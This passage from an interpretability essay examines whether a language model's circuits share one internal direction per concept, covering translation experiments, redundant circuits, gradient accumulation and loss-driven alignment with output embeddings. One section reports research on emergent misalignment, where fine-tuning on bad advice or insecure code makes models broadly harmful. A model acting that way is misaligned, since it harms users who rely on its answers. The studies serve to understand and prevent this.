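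Nanda finds this convincing for Claude, but he didn't replicate the result on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, where swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the implied concept. He suspects his questions were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris. His replications of the poetry and arithmetic tests also failed, which he thinks may be due to experimental error or a weaker model. For now, the evidence from implied concepts comes mainly from Anthropic's models.

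Another of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments shows where sharing stops. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish that never named the language, and replaced the model's direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and it gave the old currency as the franc instead of the peseta. Across eight passages, such answers changed almost every time. But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence.

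The circuits that produce Spanish text need information about which language to use, so they must get it from somewhere else in the stream. The model seems to represent the language at least twice, in a form that many circuits share and in another that the swap doesn't affect. Reuse explains the shared form, but the existence of another suggests that efficiency doesn't require a single interface for each concept.

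The model's weights also suggest that many components read from J-lens vectors. In the middle layers, the next MLP block responds about ten times as strongly to a J-lens vector as to a random direction, but its response to the directions that single neurons write to is about as weak as to random ones. This comparison favours the J-lens vectors, because the method selects directions for their effect on later layers. Sparse autoencoder features are a somewhat fairer test, since the autoencoder learns them without using later layers. The features most closely aligned with the J-space also got the strongest responses.

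### One concept in several languages

Translations are a natural way to test whether different circuits write the same direction for a concept. The English and Chinese words for "small" share no tokens, so the model has to detect them separately. After that, it could process each language with its own circuits or use the same circuits for both.

Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered a feature for largeness, which the model translated into the language of the question. The researchers then replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt. The model gave synonyms in all three languages, but only when they made the new features several times stronger than normal.

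The proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This fits better with the idea that sharing helps a model apply what it has learned in one language to another than with the idea that models share directions only to save room. If saving room were the only reason, one might expect larger models to share less. The comparison isn't conclusive, because larger models also have more to store.

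In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found similar sharing in open models. They compared the activations for 5,260 English sentences with those for their Chinese translations. In the middle layers, a sentence's activations resembled those of its translation more than those of unrelated sentences. In similar tests, they found matches between "5+3" and "five plus three", and between images and their captions.

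Wu and colleagues also tested whether the model uses a common representation, since resemblance alone doesn't show this. They subtracted the activation for "Bad" from the activation for "Good" and added the difference to Llama 3's activations while it was continuing Spanish or Chinese text. The vector from the English words changed the sentiment of the continuations about as well as vectors from their Spanish or Chinese equivalents did. Whatever controls sentiment in Spanish text therefore responds to a vector from English.

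In another experiment, Wu and colleagues had the model complete sums such as "4=1+3" and used vectors from English number words to lower the next number by one. At the best intervention strength, the model wrote "4=1+2+1" or its equivalent in over 90% of cases. They take the extra "+1" as a sign that the intervention changed the model's reasoning. But the model could read the "2" it had already written, so the extra "+1" doesn't show that a second circuit read the altered vector.

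Sharing between languages seems to be a general result of training on several of them, as expected from the reuse argument, and not just a result of English dominating the training data and other languages attaching to its circuits. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes models trained on different mixtures of languages, which formed shared representations even when no language dominated. Wu and colleagues found that BLOOM, which was trained on a fairly balanced mixture, also had similar activations for translations, although its middle layers didn't favour any language.

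### Many circuits for one task

The premise that training makes models efficient is weaker. If training made them efficient in every respect, we would expect a model to have one compact circuit for each task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found many circuits for a single task. The main task they studied was completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They searched GPT-2's computational graph for small sets of edges (connections between components) that could do the task with all other edges set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

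Two sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges out of about 32,500, both produced the right name every time. They had only 96 edges in common, or 4.1% of all the edges in either set. Two random sets of these sizes would have about 46 in common. Across 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every set. The penalty explains little of this low overlap, because the sets from 20 searches without it had only 20 edges in common.

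GPT-2 therefore contains far more circuitry than this task requires. But the test was easy to pass, since a set of edges only had to score the right name above the other name in the sentence. Chen and colleagues also tried a method that made the reduced model match the full model's probabilities for every token. With that method, even the two least similar circuits shared 34% of their edges, compared with 6% under the easier test.

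The circuits also had more in common than their small overlap suggests. The 11 edges found in every set could do the task alone with over 90% accuracy. Three of them, which form a path from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output, reached 86.7%. Removing any one of the three from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two reduced its accuracy to about 31%. Chen and colleagues could find good circuits without any of the three, but only after splitting the task by the order in which the names appear.

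More importantly, a model with shared directions could easily have many circuits that barely overlap, because different edges can use the same direction. Chen and colleagues explain that the redundancy arises because the contributions of many edges add up, so different sets of edges can produce nearly the same total. Suppose ten components each add one unit of "Mary" along a shared direction, and the right answer requires three units. Any three of the ten are enough, so there are 120 possible combinations, many with no component in common. Private links would also allow some redundancy, but a shared direction lets any component that reads it use the output of any of the ten.

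Chen and colleagues didn't measure directions, so their experiment can't show that this happens in GPT-2. It does show that "efficient" can't mean using as few components as possible. The reuse argument depends only on a narrower kind of efficiency, in which components share a format, however many there are.

### Broad and narrow solutions in fine-tuning

If training favours reuse, a model that learns something new should tend to use directions it already has. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller dataset, can test this. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code or bad medical advice can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they call emergent misalignment.

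A model could fit the medical data with a narrow rule, such as "give bad advice about medicine", or a broad one, such as "give bad advice". The narrow rule needs an extra condition. If many circuits already respond to a direction for harmful behaviour, the model can implement the broad rule just by writing to that direction.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues, including Nanda, produced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with very small changes to nine layers. Each change was a rank-1 adapter, which takes the inner product of its input with one vector and adds a second vector scaled by the result. It works much like one extra neuron without the nonlinear function. They also extracted a misalignment direction from the average activations of fine-tuned models. Different training datasets gave similar directions, with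 cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that such directions exist before fine-tuning. Adding a small subspace to the activations of an untouched model made it broadly misaligned. When the researchers removed that subspace from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell to 0%, compared with 27.5% when they removed a random subspace of the same size. Fine-tuning seems to have spread the bad behaviour through directions that the model's circuits already read, and it didn't create a broad substitute when those directions were unavailable.

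Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that there is one general misalignment direction. In the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3.1, the directions from training on bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost at right angles (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. The format of the data mattered as well as its content. In Qwen2.5-32B, rewriting the bad medical advice as code produced a direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.46 to the original.

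Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models behaved most harmfully on prompts whose activations in the original model were close to those of the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between this distance and harmfulness was −0.73. The models therefore learned a rule broader than the narrow one but far from universal. Similarly, the findings on refusal show that different kinds of refusal share a direction only in part.

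It's also unclear how strongly training pushes models toward the broad solution. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The models learned the narrow task first, and stopping training early usually avoided the broader effect while keeping over 90% of task performance. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model, and none gave better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. The results are compatible, because a model stopped at 90% of its final performance probably has a higher loss. Perhaps models learn the narrow solution quickly and the broad one during the last improvements on the task.

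The phenomenon itself may be fragile. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in *An Emergent Mirage* but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data, and that previously reported signs of it inside the model didn't consistently match the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning therefore only moderately supports the claim that training favours reuse. The best evidence comes from removing the subspace, which directly tests whether training relies on what the model already has.

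### What efficiency leaves unexplained

Even if training reliably reuses existing directions, that doesn't explain how circuits first came to share them. In fine-tuning, the circuits that read a direction are already in place, so a new circuit that writes to that direction is useful immediately. When the original training begins, there is no shared direction for a new circuit to use.

Gradient descent responds only to the loss on the current examples, so it can't compare designs in advance, as programmers can when they agree on an interface. Suppose a model already has a private link for every writer and reader of "basketball", and all the links work perfectly. A shared direction would need shorter vectors and leave more room in the residual stream, but if the loss on the training examples can't go any lower, the gradient is zero and the weights don't change.

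Weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks the weights, could push a network somewhat towards sharing a direction. It favours weights with a small total squared length, and in the table above the shared direction needs only a tenth of the total that private links do. Researchers have proposed a similar explanation for grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later finds a general rule. On this account, the network shifts to the general rule because it achieves the same loss with smaller weights.

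*When Data Falls Short* (2025) challenges this explanation with networks that learned general solutions to modular arithmetic without weight decay, even though their weights grew during training. This shows that a network can find a general solution without an explicit penalty on its weights. The growth is measured from the untrained networks, however, so the general solutions may still have needed smaller weights than memorising would have.

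The reuse argument gives a good reason why a model with shared directions would work well, and the experiments show that trained models do share many directions. But the argument doesn't explain why separate components move towards the same direction during training, when each update comes from a few examples that involve only some of those components. Nanda's second argument, about how such updates add up, is meant to explain this.

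## The argument from gradients that add up

Nanda's second argument is about how separate circuits could come to agree when nothing coordinates them. It takes up one paragraph of his response in Dehaene and colleagues, where he offers it as a possible reason why a concept's internal direction resembles its output embedding. It has five steps:

1. Sharing a direction is a coordination problem. It doesn't matter which direction carries "basketball", but all the writers and readers have to agree on one.
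2. Any one prompt involves only a small fraction of them, so no single update can bring them all into line.
3. The backward pass, which computes how each weight should change to reduce the loss, may reinforce a somewhat arbitrary direction each time.
4. These directions all lean at least slightly towards the output embedding of "basketball".
5. Over many updates, the part they have in common adds up and the other parts cancel.

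If all five hold, the circuits converge on one direction, which lines up with the output embedding. Nanda describes the adding up of gradients as constructive interference, the physics term for waves in step combining into a larger wave.

The argument depends heavily on the fourth step, and Nanda says only that the lean could exist "for a wide range of possible reasons". *How to track your tangent space* (2026) mentions one: the network has to decode its representations with the unembedding matrix at the end anyway, so it may be easiest to organise concepts that way throughout. For now, this section assumes that a slight lean exists.

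### How a slight lean adds up

We can model a writer's vector as the sum of many updates of length 1. Each update has a component of 0.05 along u, the output embedding scaled to length 1, and the rest of the update points in a random direction perpendicular to u. A single update is 87 degrees away from u, so its tilt toward u would be hard to notice.

After T updates, the components along u add up to 0.05T. The random components partly cancel, and their sum has a typical length of only about √T, like the distance covered in a random walk. The cosine similarity between the total and u is therefore about

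0.05T / √((0.05T)² + T)

| Updates | Component along u | Length of the rest | Cosine with u | Cosine between two writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The last column compares two writers that went through separate updates, such as the neurons that recognise Michael Jordan and those that recognise LeBron James. Their random parts are unrelated, so the cosine between the two writers' directions is the product of their cosines with u. Even if the writers are never active on the same text, both directions approach u, so they also approach each other, though more slowly than they approach u.

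A smaller lean needs many more updates. Reaching a cosine of 0.71 takes about 1/a² updates for a lean of a, so a lean of 0.05 takes about 400 updates and a lean of 0.01 takes about 10,000.

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, used similar reasoning to explain why networks that could simply memorise their training data often learn general patterns instead. Suppose that examples a and b each offer two equally good ways to reduce the loss, and that one of these ways is common to both. Their gradients add up to

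g = g_a1 + 2g_ab + g_b1

so the weights move twice as far along the common component g_ab as along either of the others. With many examples the advantage grows. The loss falls at a rate proportional to the squared length of the summed gradient. For m examples with gradients of equal length, that is m times the squared length of one gradient if they are all at right angles, and m² times if they are identical. Agreement therefore makes the loss fall m times faster. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) makes the same comparison and defines a measure of coherence that is 1 when all the examples have identical gradients and 0 when the gradients average to nothing.

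Chatterjee tested the idea by shuffling the labels of some images of handwritten digits. Correctly labelled images should have more in common with each other than mislabelled ones do, so a network should learn them faster, and it did.

This doesn't yet explain why separate circuits would agree. Chatterjee's argument is about weights that several examples share, but the neurons for Jordan and LeBron have separate weights. A text about Jordan alone changes the writing vectors of the Jordan neurons and leaves the LeBron neurons unchanged. Even if texts about the two players push along the same direction in the residual stream, their gradients on these neurons' weights don't overlap. Something has to connect the two sets of neurons. It could be the output embedding, as in the table, or the readers, since both players share them.

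### Writers and readers that train each other

A small model illustrates what the readers contribute. Suppose N writers with vectors w_1, …, w_N and M readers with vectors r_1, …, r_M all handle one concept. Training gains something, with strength p, whenever a reader picks up the concept from a writer, and something, with strength q, whenever a writer raises the score of the matching word. The quantity to increase is

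p × (sum of w_j · r_i over all writers j and readers i) + q × (sum of w_j · u over all writers j)

Most prompts involve only a few of these pairs, so p and q stand for averages over many prompts. Gradient ascent then changes the vectors at the rates

dw_j/dt = p(r_1 + … + r_M) + qu

dr_i/dt = p(w_1 + … + w_N)

The right-hand side of the first equation is the same for every writer, so the difference between any two writers stays constant while their average grows. If w̄ and r̄ are the average writer and the average reader, then dw̄/dt = pM r̄ + qu and dr̄/dt = pN w̄. The larger either average is, the faster the other grows. If q is zero, the two equations combine to give d²w̄/dt² = p²NM w̄, so the shared component grows exponentially at the rate p√(NM).

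For example, ten writers and ten readers with p = 1 and q = 0 have a growth rate of 10. If all 20 vectors start at right angles to each other with length 1, the cosine between any two writers rises from 0 to 0.22 at time 0.1, 0.72 at time 0.2 and 0.95 at time 0.3. By time 0.3, the shared component has grown about twentyfold, whereas with one writer and one reader it would have grown by only 35%.

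These writers agree although q is zero. In the model, then, circuits don't need the output embedding in order to coordinate. Without it, they settle on whatever direction their random starting vectors happened to favour. The output embedding only tilts the result. Solving the equations with q included shows that the shared component ends up pointing along

x_0 + (q / (p√M)) u

where x_0 = √N w̄(0) + √M r̄(0) is what the random start contributes. With ten readers, p = q = 1 and starting vectors of length 1, x_0 has a length of about 1.4 and the second term a length of 0.32, so the final direction has a cosine of only 0.22 with u. If the starting vectors have a length of 0.1 instead, the cosine is 0.91. Small starting weights give the steady pull towards u time to outweigh the accident. More readers have the opposite effect. With 1,000 of them and the same small start, the cosine falls back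 to 0.22, because the readers and writers reinforce each other so quickly that the accident has grown before q can do much.

The model leaves out much of what happens in a real network, where the gain from a stronger signal tails off once the readers detect the concept reliably. If that happened at time 0.2 in the example, the writers would stay at a cosine of 0.72. Normalisation also limits growth, because strengthening "basketball" weakens everything else in the stream. Weight decay should help the writers agree, because it shrinks the leftover differences between them while the shared component keeps growing, as long as p√(NM) exceeds the decay rate. The model also treats every pair alike. If some pairs work together more often than others, differences between writers can grow as well, which matters for concepts with separate groups of users.

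The model's most serious omission is probably that a network learns many concepts at once. Nothing in the model keeps "basketball" and "Chicago" apart, and each step of real training combines the gradients for both with momentum and weight decay. *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (2026) reports that in networks learning several modular arithmetic tasks together, the main directions of the combined updates were no more informative about the learned features than random directions. Gradients computed separately for each task gave consistent directions that did match the features.

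### A race between shared and private routes

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, developed the published theory closest to this model. Their networks are linear except for switches, fixed in advance, that turn parts of the network on or off for each example. With ten kinds of input and ten kinds of output, for example, each of the 100 combinations can be a separate task. Each kind of input has its own weights into a hidden layer, as writers do, and each kind of output has its own weights out of it, as readers do. The network can give each task its own route through the hidden layer, have small groups of tasks share a route, or send all 100 through one.

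All these arrangements can solve the tasks perfectly, but they learn at different speeds. Other things being equal, if P tasks share a route, its hidden weights learn at a rate proportional to P, and its input and output weights at a rate proportional to √P. With 100 tasks on one route, the input and output weights learn ten times as fast as they would on private routes. The writer–reader model also gives a factor of ten for ten writers and ten readers.

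Saxe and colleagues' theory also includes the saturation that the simple model leaves out, because every rate in it is proportional to the remaining error. When a network has both shared and private routes, the shared ones reduce the error first, which leaves little for the private ones to learn. This fills part of the gap in the reuse argument, because gradient descent doesn't have to compare finished designs if the shared design is learned faster.

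The advantage of shared routes depends on how many combinations training covers and on small starting weights. In simulations with ten inputs and ten outputs, shared routes reliably dominated only when training covered at least about 40% of the combinations. The networks could then also perform the unseen combinations. Saxe and colleagues found about the same threshold with transformed images, using 1,600 tasks built from small photographs and 10,000 built from handwritten digits. When the starting weights were large, the networks still learned every training task, but they kept a separate representation for each kind of input and failed on unseen combinations.

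It is unclear which of these regimes a large language model starts in. The theory also gives every route access to a common hidden layer and fixes the switches by hand, whereas a transformer has to learn when each neuron should fire. Since the theory has nothing like a vocabulary, it supports the claim that circuits will share a direction, but not that this direction will be u.

### Updates in real networks

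The two equations of the writer–reader model have a counterpart in transformers. *The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) starts with one token's contribution to the gradient of a weight matrix, which is an outer product, δaᵀ, where a is the matrix's input and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. For a matrix that reads from the residual stream, a is the normalised stream, so reading vectors move along directions that the stream already contains. For a matrix that writes to the stream, δ depends on how all later components, including the unembedding matrix, respond to changes in the stream, so writing vectors move along directions that those components respond to.

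Ruscio and Thompson used saved checkpoints of Pythia-410M, a small open model, to measure whether the gradients for writing matrices lean towards the output embeddings. They took the 50 directions, out of 1,024, through which the unembedding matrix acts most strongly. If the leading gradient directions were random, about 5% of their squared length would lie in the subspace spanned by these 50. The measured share was close to 5% at step 64, rose to 24% at step 1,000, and had fallen to about 7% in training runs continued from the final checkpoint. The writing matrices themselves were also most concentrated in this subspace at step 1,000, at 2.5 times the random level.

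The kind of lean that Nanda assumes therefore exists, but mostly near the start of a 143,000-step training run. The measurement also covers the output embeddings as a group, so it doesn't show that updates involving "basketball" lean towards the embedding of "basketball" in particular.

The evidence on cancellation fits the argument less well. In the continued runs, more than 90% of the length of the individual tokens' gradients cancelled in the matrices that compute queries and keys. But the cancellation was just as strong within the stream's 50 main directions as outside them, so it made the updates smaller without selecting a direction. According to the accumulation argument, cancellation should remove the arbitrary part of the gradients and leave the common part. Heavy cancellation doesn't necessarily do this, although Ruscio and Thompson tested broad subspaces late in training, and individual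 concepts might behave differently early on.

*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) provides better evidence that weak regularities in single updates can build up into strong ones. It examines networks of 24 residual blocks trained to classify images, and compares the reading and writing matrices within each block. Training left a distinctive pattern in the product of the two matrices. A score for this pattern stayed at about 0.15 in the individual gradients but rose to about 4.0 in the weights. Shuffling the gradients between blocks weakened the pattern by 68%, and adding artificial updates with the right correlation produced it without any real training. The paper presents its explanation as plausible but not proven. The two matrices also belong to the same block, so coordinating them is easier than coordinating circuits in different layers.

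Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, compared gradients across layers. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the error signal passes backwards through the addition unchanged, apart from a correction for what the layer itself computes. Neighbouring layers should therefore receive similar gradients. In a 16-layer network for recognising handwritten digits, the leading directions of neighbouring layers' gradients had an average cosine of 0.95 before the first update, while those of the weights had an average of 0.04. Training raised the figure for the weights to 0.96. Without residual connections, the agreement between gradients had fallen to chance by the end of training.

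Jeong and colleagues also found that layers can lose their agreement. They removed the nonlinear function from the same kind of network and started it from tiny weights. After one pass through the data, neighbouring layers agreed almost perfectly, with a cosine of 0.99. By the fifteenth pass the cosine was about 0.19, although the network still classified digits well soon afterwards. In a purely linear network, layers can rotate relative to one another without raising the loss, and the Adam optimiser kept rotating them. When Jeong and colleagues removed the rotation from each update, most of the agreement remained. With a nonlinear function, these rotations raise the loss, which helps explain why ordinary networks keep an agreement once gradients have created it.

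In Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, the matrices that compute queries, keys and MLP inputs read most strongly from directions similar to those read in neighbouring layers, with average cosines of 0.61 to 0.82. The matrices that write to the stream also have similar strongest write directions across neighbouring layers (0.70 and 0.89). The exception is the matrices that determine what attention heads copy, at 0.13. These figures describe only the single strongest direction of each matrix, which need not belong to any recognisable concept, but they show that separate layers of a large model come to use common directions in the stream.

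### Other leans and early accidents

Training text isn't varied enough for the arbitrary part of each update to be independent of all the others, which was an assumption in the table of accumulating updates. Suppose 10,000 updates come in 100 groups of 100, and the arbitrary part is identical within each group, perhaps because the texts are near-copies of one article. The component along u is still 500, but each group adds 100 units in its own arbitrary direction, and these 100 contributions have a combined length of about 1,000. The cosine with u is 0.45, the same as after 100 independent updates.

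More training would eventually fix that, but not a second consistent lean. If each update also has a component of 0.1 along some direction v at right angles to u, the total ends up pointing between u and v, and its cosine with u never rises above 0.45, however long training lasts. The argument shows that the strongest systematic lean dominates the total, but it doesn't by itself explain why that should be the lean towards the output embedding.

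A competing influence on the final direction is the input embedding, the vector that the stream starts with when the current token is "basketball". Readers of "basketball" receive this vector whenever a text names the sport, and as they adapt to it, they pull the writers toward it too. In the writer–reader model, an input embedding e that acts on the readers with strength s adds a term (s / (p√N)) e to the final direction. With equal numbers of writers and readers, which influence is stronger depends only on whether q or s is larger.

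The directions that already dominate the stream are another competing influence. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, argue that training amplifies the directions along which a model's activations already vary, and that the unequal frequencies of words in the training text contribute to the imbalance. In the language models they tested, directions derived from the activations carried unusually large gradients. Ruscio and Thompson found a similar pattern in reading matrices. When they continued training Pythia-410M on ordinary text, the share of the gradient in the stream's 50 main directions matched the share of the activations there almost exactly. Adam roughly halved this concentration. A common word could therefore pull the directions of rarer concepts towards its own.

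*Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) objects that the intuition behind Chatterjee's argument holds only at the very beginning of training, when the network still gets most examples wrong. Once it has learned the regular examples, a small set of hard ones strongly influences the gradient. For example, when a quarter or half of the labels were shuffled in Chatterjee's own experiment, the correctly labelled images at first accounted for most of the fall in the loss, but the mislabelled ones took over after a few steps.

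If the first phase of training matters most, accidents in that phase may have lasting effects. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves that in networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights, most neurons turn towards a few directions while their weights are still tiny and the network's predictions have hardly changed. The data determine these directions, and each neuron's starting weights influence which one it approaches. This looks a lot like coordination, since many neurons end up using few directions. But the paper also gives a simple dataset on which this early alignment leaves the network stuck at a poor solution, even with infinitely many neurons and unlimited training time.

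For "basketball", an accidental choice of direction would do less harm. By the rotation argument, circuits that all used the same arbitrary direction would work perfectly well together. Lock-in is therefore a problem only for the part of Nanda's conclusion about matching the output embedding. If anything, it helps the circuits to share a direction.

### The canonical representation hypothesis

A more general theory comes from Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*. Their canonical representation hypothesis concerns any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and it relates three matrices on the output side:

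- H, the average of hhᵀ, where h is the layer's output. It records the directions along which the representation varies.
- G, the average of ggᵀ, where g is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to h. It records the directions to which the loss is sensitive.
- Z = WWᵀ, which records the directions in which the weights are strong.

Under the hypothesis, training makes all three proportional to each other. The same three relations hold on the input side, which gives six in all.

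The proof rests on a balance at the end of training. If the representation has stopped changing on average, then

0 = (learning) − 2γH + ηz²G

where γ is the strength of weight decay, η the learning rate, and z the average squared length of the layer's input. Weight decay contracts the representation, while the noise in the gradients expands it along the directions to which the loss is sensitive. Ziyin and colleagues prove that if the weights are also at a local minimum and their fluctuations have become steady, the balance forces H, G and Z into proportion. The proof assumes that the lengths of the activations and gradients stay close to their averages, but it doesn't depend on the type of network or on the loss function.

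In practice the conditions conflict, because the weights can satisfy them all only if the updates stop varying. The theory therefore predicts partial failures, in which the matrices have the same main directions but the strengths in one grow as a power of those in the other. Ziyin and colleagues found close alignment in the last layers of an image classifier. In a six-layer transformer, H and G were better aligned than several baselines. The strengths in H grew as the cube of those in G in the first layer, as the square in the second, and in direct proportion after that. Stronger weight decay improved the alignment in their fully connected networks.

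This mechanism concerns where training settles, whereas Nanda's argument explains how circuits first come to share a direction. Later theory gives the endpoint a larger role. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) argues that when many solutions fit the data equally well, the training algorithm favors one of them, and that this bias can lead different networks to the same representation. That would help explain the earlier puzzle of why a model whose private links already work well would ever change.

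Despite its name, the canonical representation hypothesis also doesn't identify a canonical direction for each concept. Suppose one circuit writes "basketball" as (1, 0) for one reader in texts about Jordan, and another circuit writes it as (0, 1) for a different reader in texts about LeBron, equally often. Although these links are entirely private, the representation varies equally in both directions, the loss is equally sensitive to both, and the weights are equally strong in both. H, G and Z are therefore all proportional to the identity matrix, and the alignment is perfect. The hypothesis predicts that writers as a group will use the same subspace as readers as a group. Within that subspace, full alignment makes every direction equally strong, so it can't determine which direction represents "basketball".

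### Related concepts that help one another

Nanda's constructive interference happens between training updates and involves a single concept. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for an effect between different concepts while a trained model processes one input.

They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. Each word i gets a direction w_i in a space with far fewer dimensions than there are words. The network's estimate of whether word i is present depends on

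|w_i|² f_i + (sum of ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ f_j over all other words j) + b_i

where f_i is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't, and b_i is a constant. The network then turns negative values into zero. The middle term is interference from other words. In the usual account of superposition it is noise, which the network filters out with a negative b_i.

When words tend to occur together, the noise from one can help the autoencoder reconstruct another. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passages, so the autoencoder gives them overlapping directions, and "December" helps it reconstruct "Christmas". If a passage lists all the months, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel, so the autoencoder doesn't wrongly reconstruct that word. "Beatles" is the clearest case. The autoencoder reconstructs it very poorly when given that word alone, but the surrounding words improve the reconstruction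 in 81% of the test passages that contain it.

Weight decay encourages this arrangement because it penalizes the squared length of the directions. Filtering out interference requires a direction of about length 1 for every word, for a total squared length of about 10,000. If the words' correlations leave only about 800 important patterns of variation, directions that follow these patterns can have a total of about 800. The same effect can produce circles like those that Engels and colleagues found for the months. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the directions reflect that order.

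Not every word works this way. In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words fairly well, while 4,073 others needed the nonlinear filter. The experiment also only compresses and reconstructs words, without any circuits, so its results may not carry over to every layer of a language model.

If they carry over, a concept can still have a canonical direction, one that all the circuits that write it share, but that direction won't be independent of its neighbours. Part of the signal for "Beatles" comes from the names of the band's members. Adding the "Beatles" direction alone could then not be enough to represent the Beatles, and ablating it would also remove some of the evidence for related words.

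Correlated concepts also complicate the accumulation argument. Texts that train the circuits for "basketball" often mention stadiums, players and the NBA, so the updates should lean towards those concepts as well as towards the output embedding. If each update leans by 0.05 towards the output embedding and by 0.03 towards a perpendicular direction for "NBA", the total approaches a cosine of 0.86 with the output embedding and stays there. The lean towards "NBA" doesn't cancel out, because the two concepts occur together. If Prieto and colleagues are right, training may not correct it either, since a "basketball" direction that overlaps a little with "NBA" can be better for prediction than one that doesn't.

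## Why the shared direction would line up with the output embedding

The accumulation argument assumes that each update leans at least slightly towards the output embedding. The most obvious source of this lean is the training loss. Its error signal enters the network through the output embeddings, so it starts out as a combination of them.

### The push from the next-token loss

Suppose the correct next token is y. The loss for this prediction is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gave y. If u_k is the output embedding of token k and h is the final residual stream after normalisation, writing out the softmax gives

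L = −⟨u_y, h⟩ + log (sum of e^⟨u_k, h⟩ over all tokens k)

The derivative of the first term with respect to h is −u_y. The derivative of the second is the average of all the output embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities. So

∂L/∂h = (sum of p_k u_k over all tokens k) − u_y

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it pushes h towards the correct token's output embedding and away from the average of all output embeddings, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities.

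For example, take a vocabulary of three tokens with output embeddings (1, 0) for "basketball", (0, 1) for "baseball" and (−1, 0) for "Chicago".

| Final stream | Correct token | Probability of basketball, baseball, Chicago | Push | Cosine of push with "basketball" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | basketball | 33%, 33%, 33% | (1.00, −0.33) | 0.95 |
| (2, 0) | basketball | 87%, 12%, 2% | (0.15, −0.12) | 0.79 |
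| (2, 0) | baseball | 87%, 12%, 2% | (−0.85, 0.88) | −0.69 |

When the next word is "basketball" and the model spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary, training pushes the hidden state strongly, and almost directly along the output embedding of "basketball". Once the model gives "basketball" a high probability, the push is less than a fifth as strong, and a larger share of it goes into suppressing "baseball", the only other word with substantial probability. If the model gives "basketball" a high probability but a different word comes next, the push points away from "basketball".

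When a neuron that writes directly to the final stream fires with strength a, it adds aw to the stream, where w is its writing vector. One update therefore changes w by the push times a and the learning rate. If the neuron mostly fires when "basketball" comes next, most of the pushes it receives contain the output embedding of "basketball", while the rival tokens vary from one text to another. As a result, w leans strongly towards that embedding.

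The same formula also gives the gradient for an output embedding, which is a multiple of h. The output embedding of "basketball" therefore moves towards the final stream wherever "basketball" is correct. Elsewhere it moves away, in proportion to the probability the model wrongly gave "basketball". The directions the circuits write and the output embedding approach each other, and much of the change may be in the output embedding. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, tracked both embedding matrices in a version of the open model OLMo-1B. After 20,000 steps, the average cosine between the embeddings and their starting values was about 0.56 for the output embeddings and 0.87 for the input embeddings.

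### What later layers do to the push

Most writers have many layers after them. If a single block F follows a writer, then h_final = h + F(h), and the push that reaches the writer is

g + F′ᵀg

where g is the push on the final stream and F′ is the Jacobian of the block. The second term is the correction for what the block itself computes. With n blocks the expression expands into 2ⁿ terms, and only one of them is the original g. Ten blocks already give 1,024 terms. The algebra doesn't settle whether g dominates, since that depends on how strongly the later blocks respond.

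Averaged over contexts, this is close to the J-lens vector for "basketball" at layer ℓ, which is J_ℓᵀu. If the model's errors and its Jacobians vary independently, the average push on a writer is a combination of J-lens vectors. The gradient explanation therefore predicts that writers match the J-lens vectors of their own layer. It predicts a match with the output embedding only where the remaining layers, on average, leave that direction unchanged.

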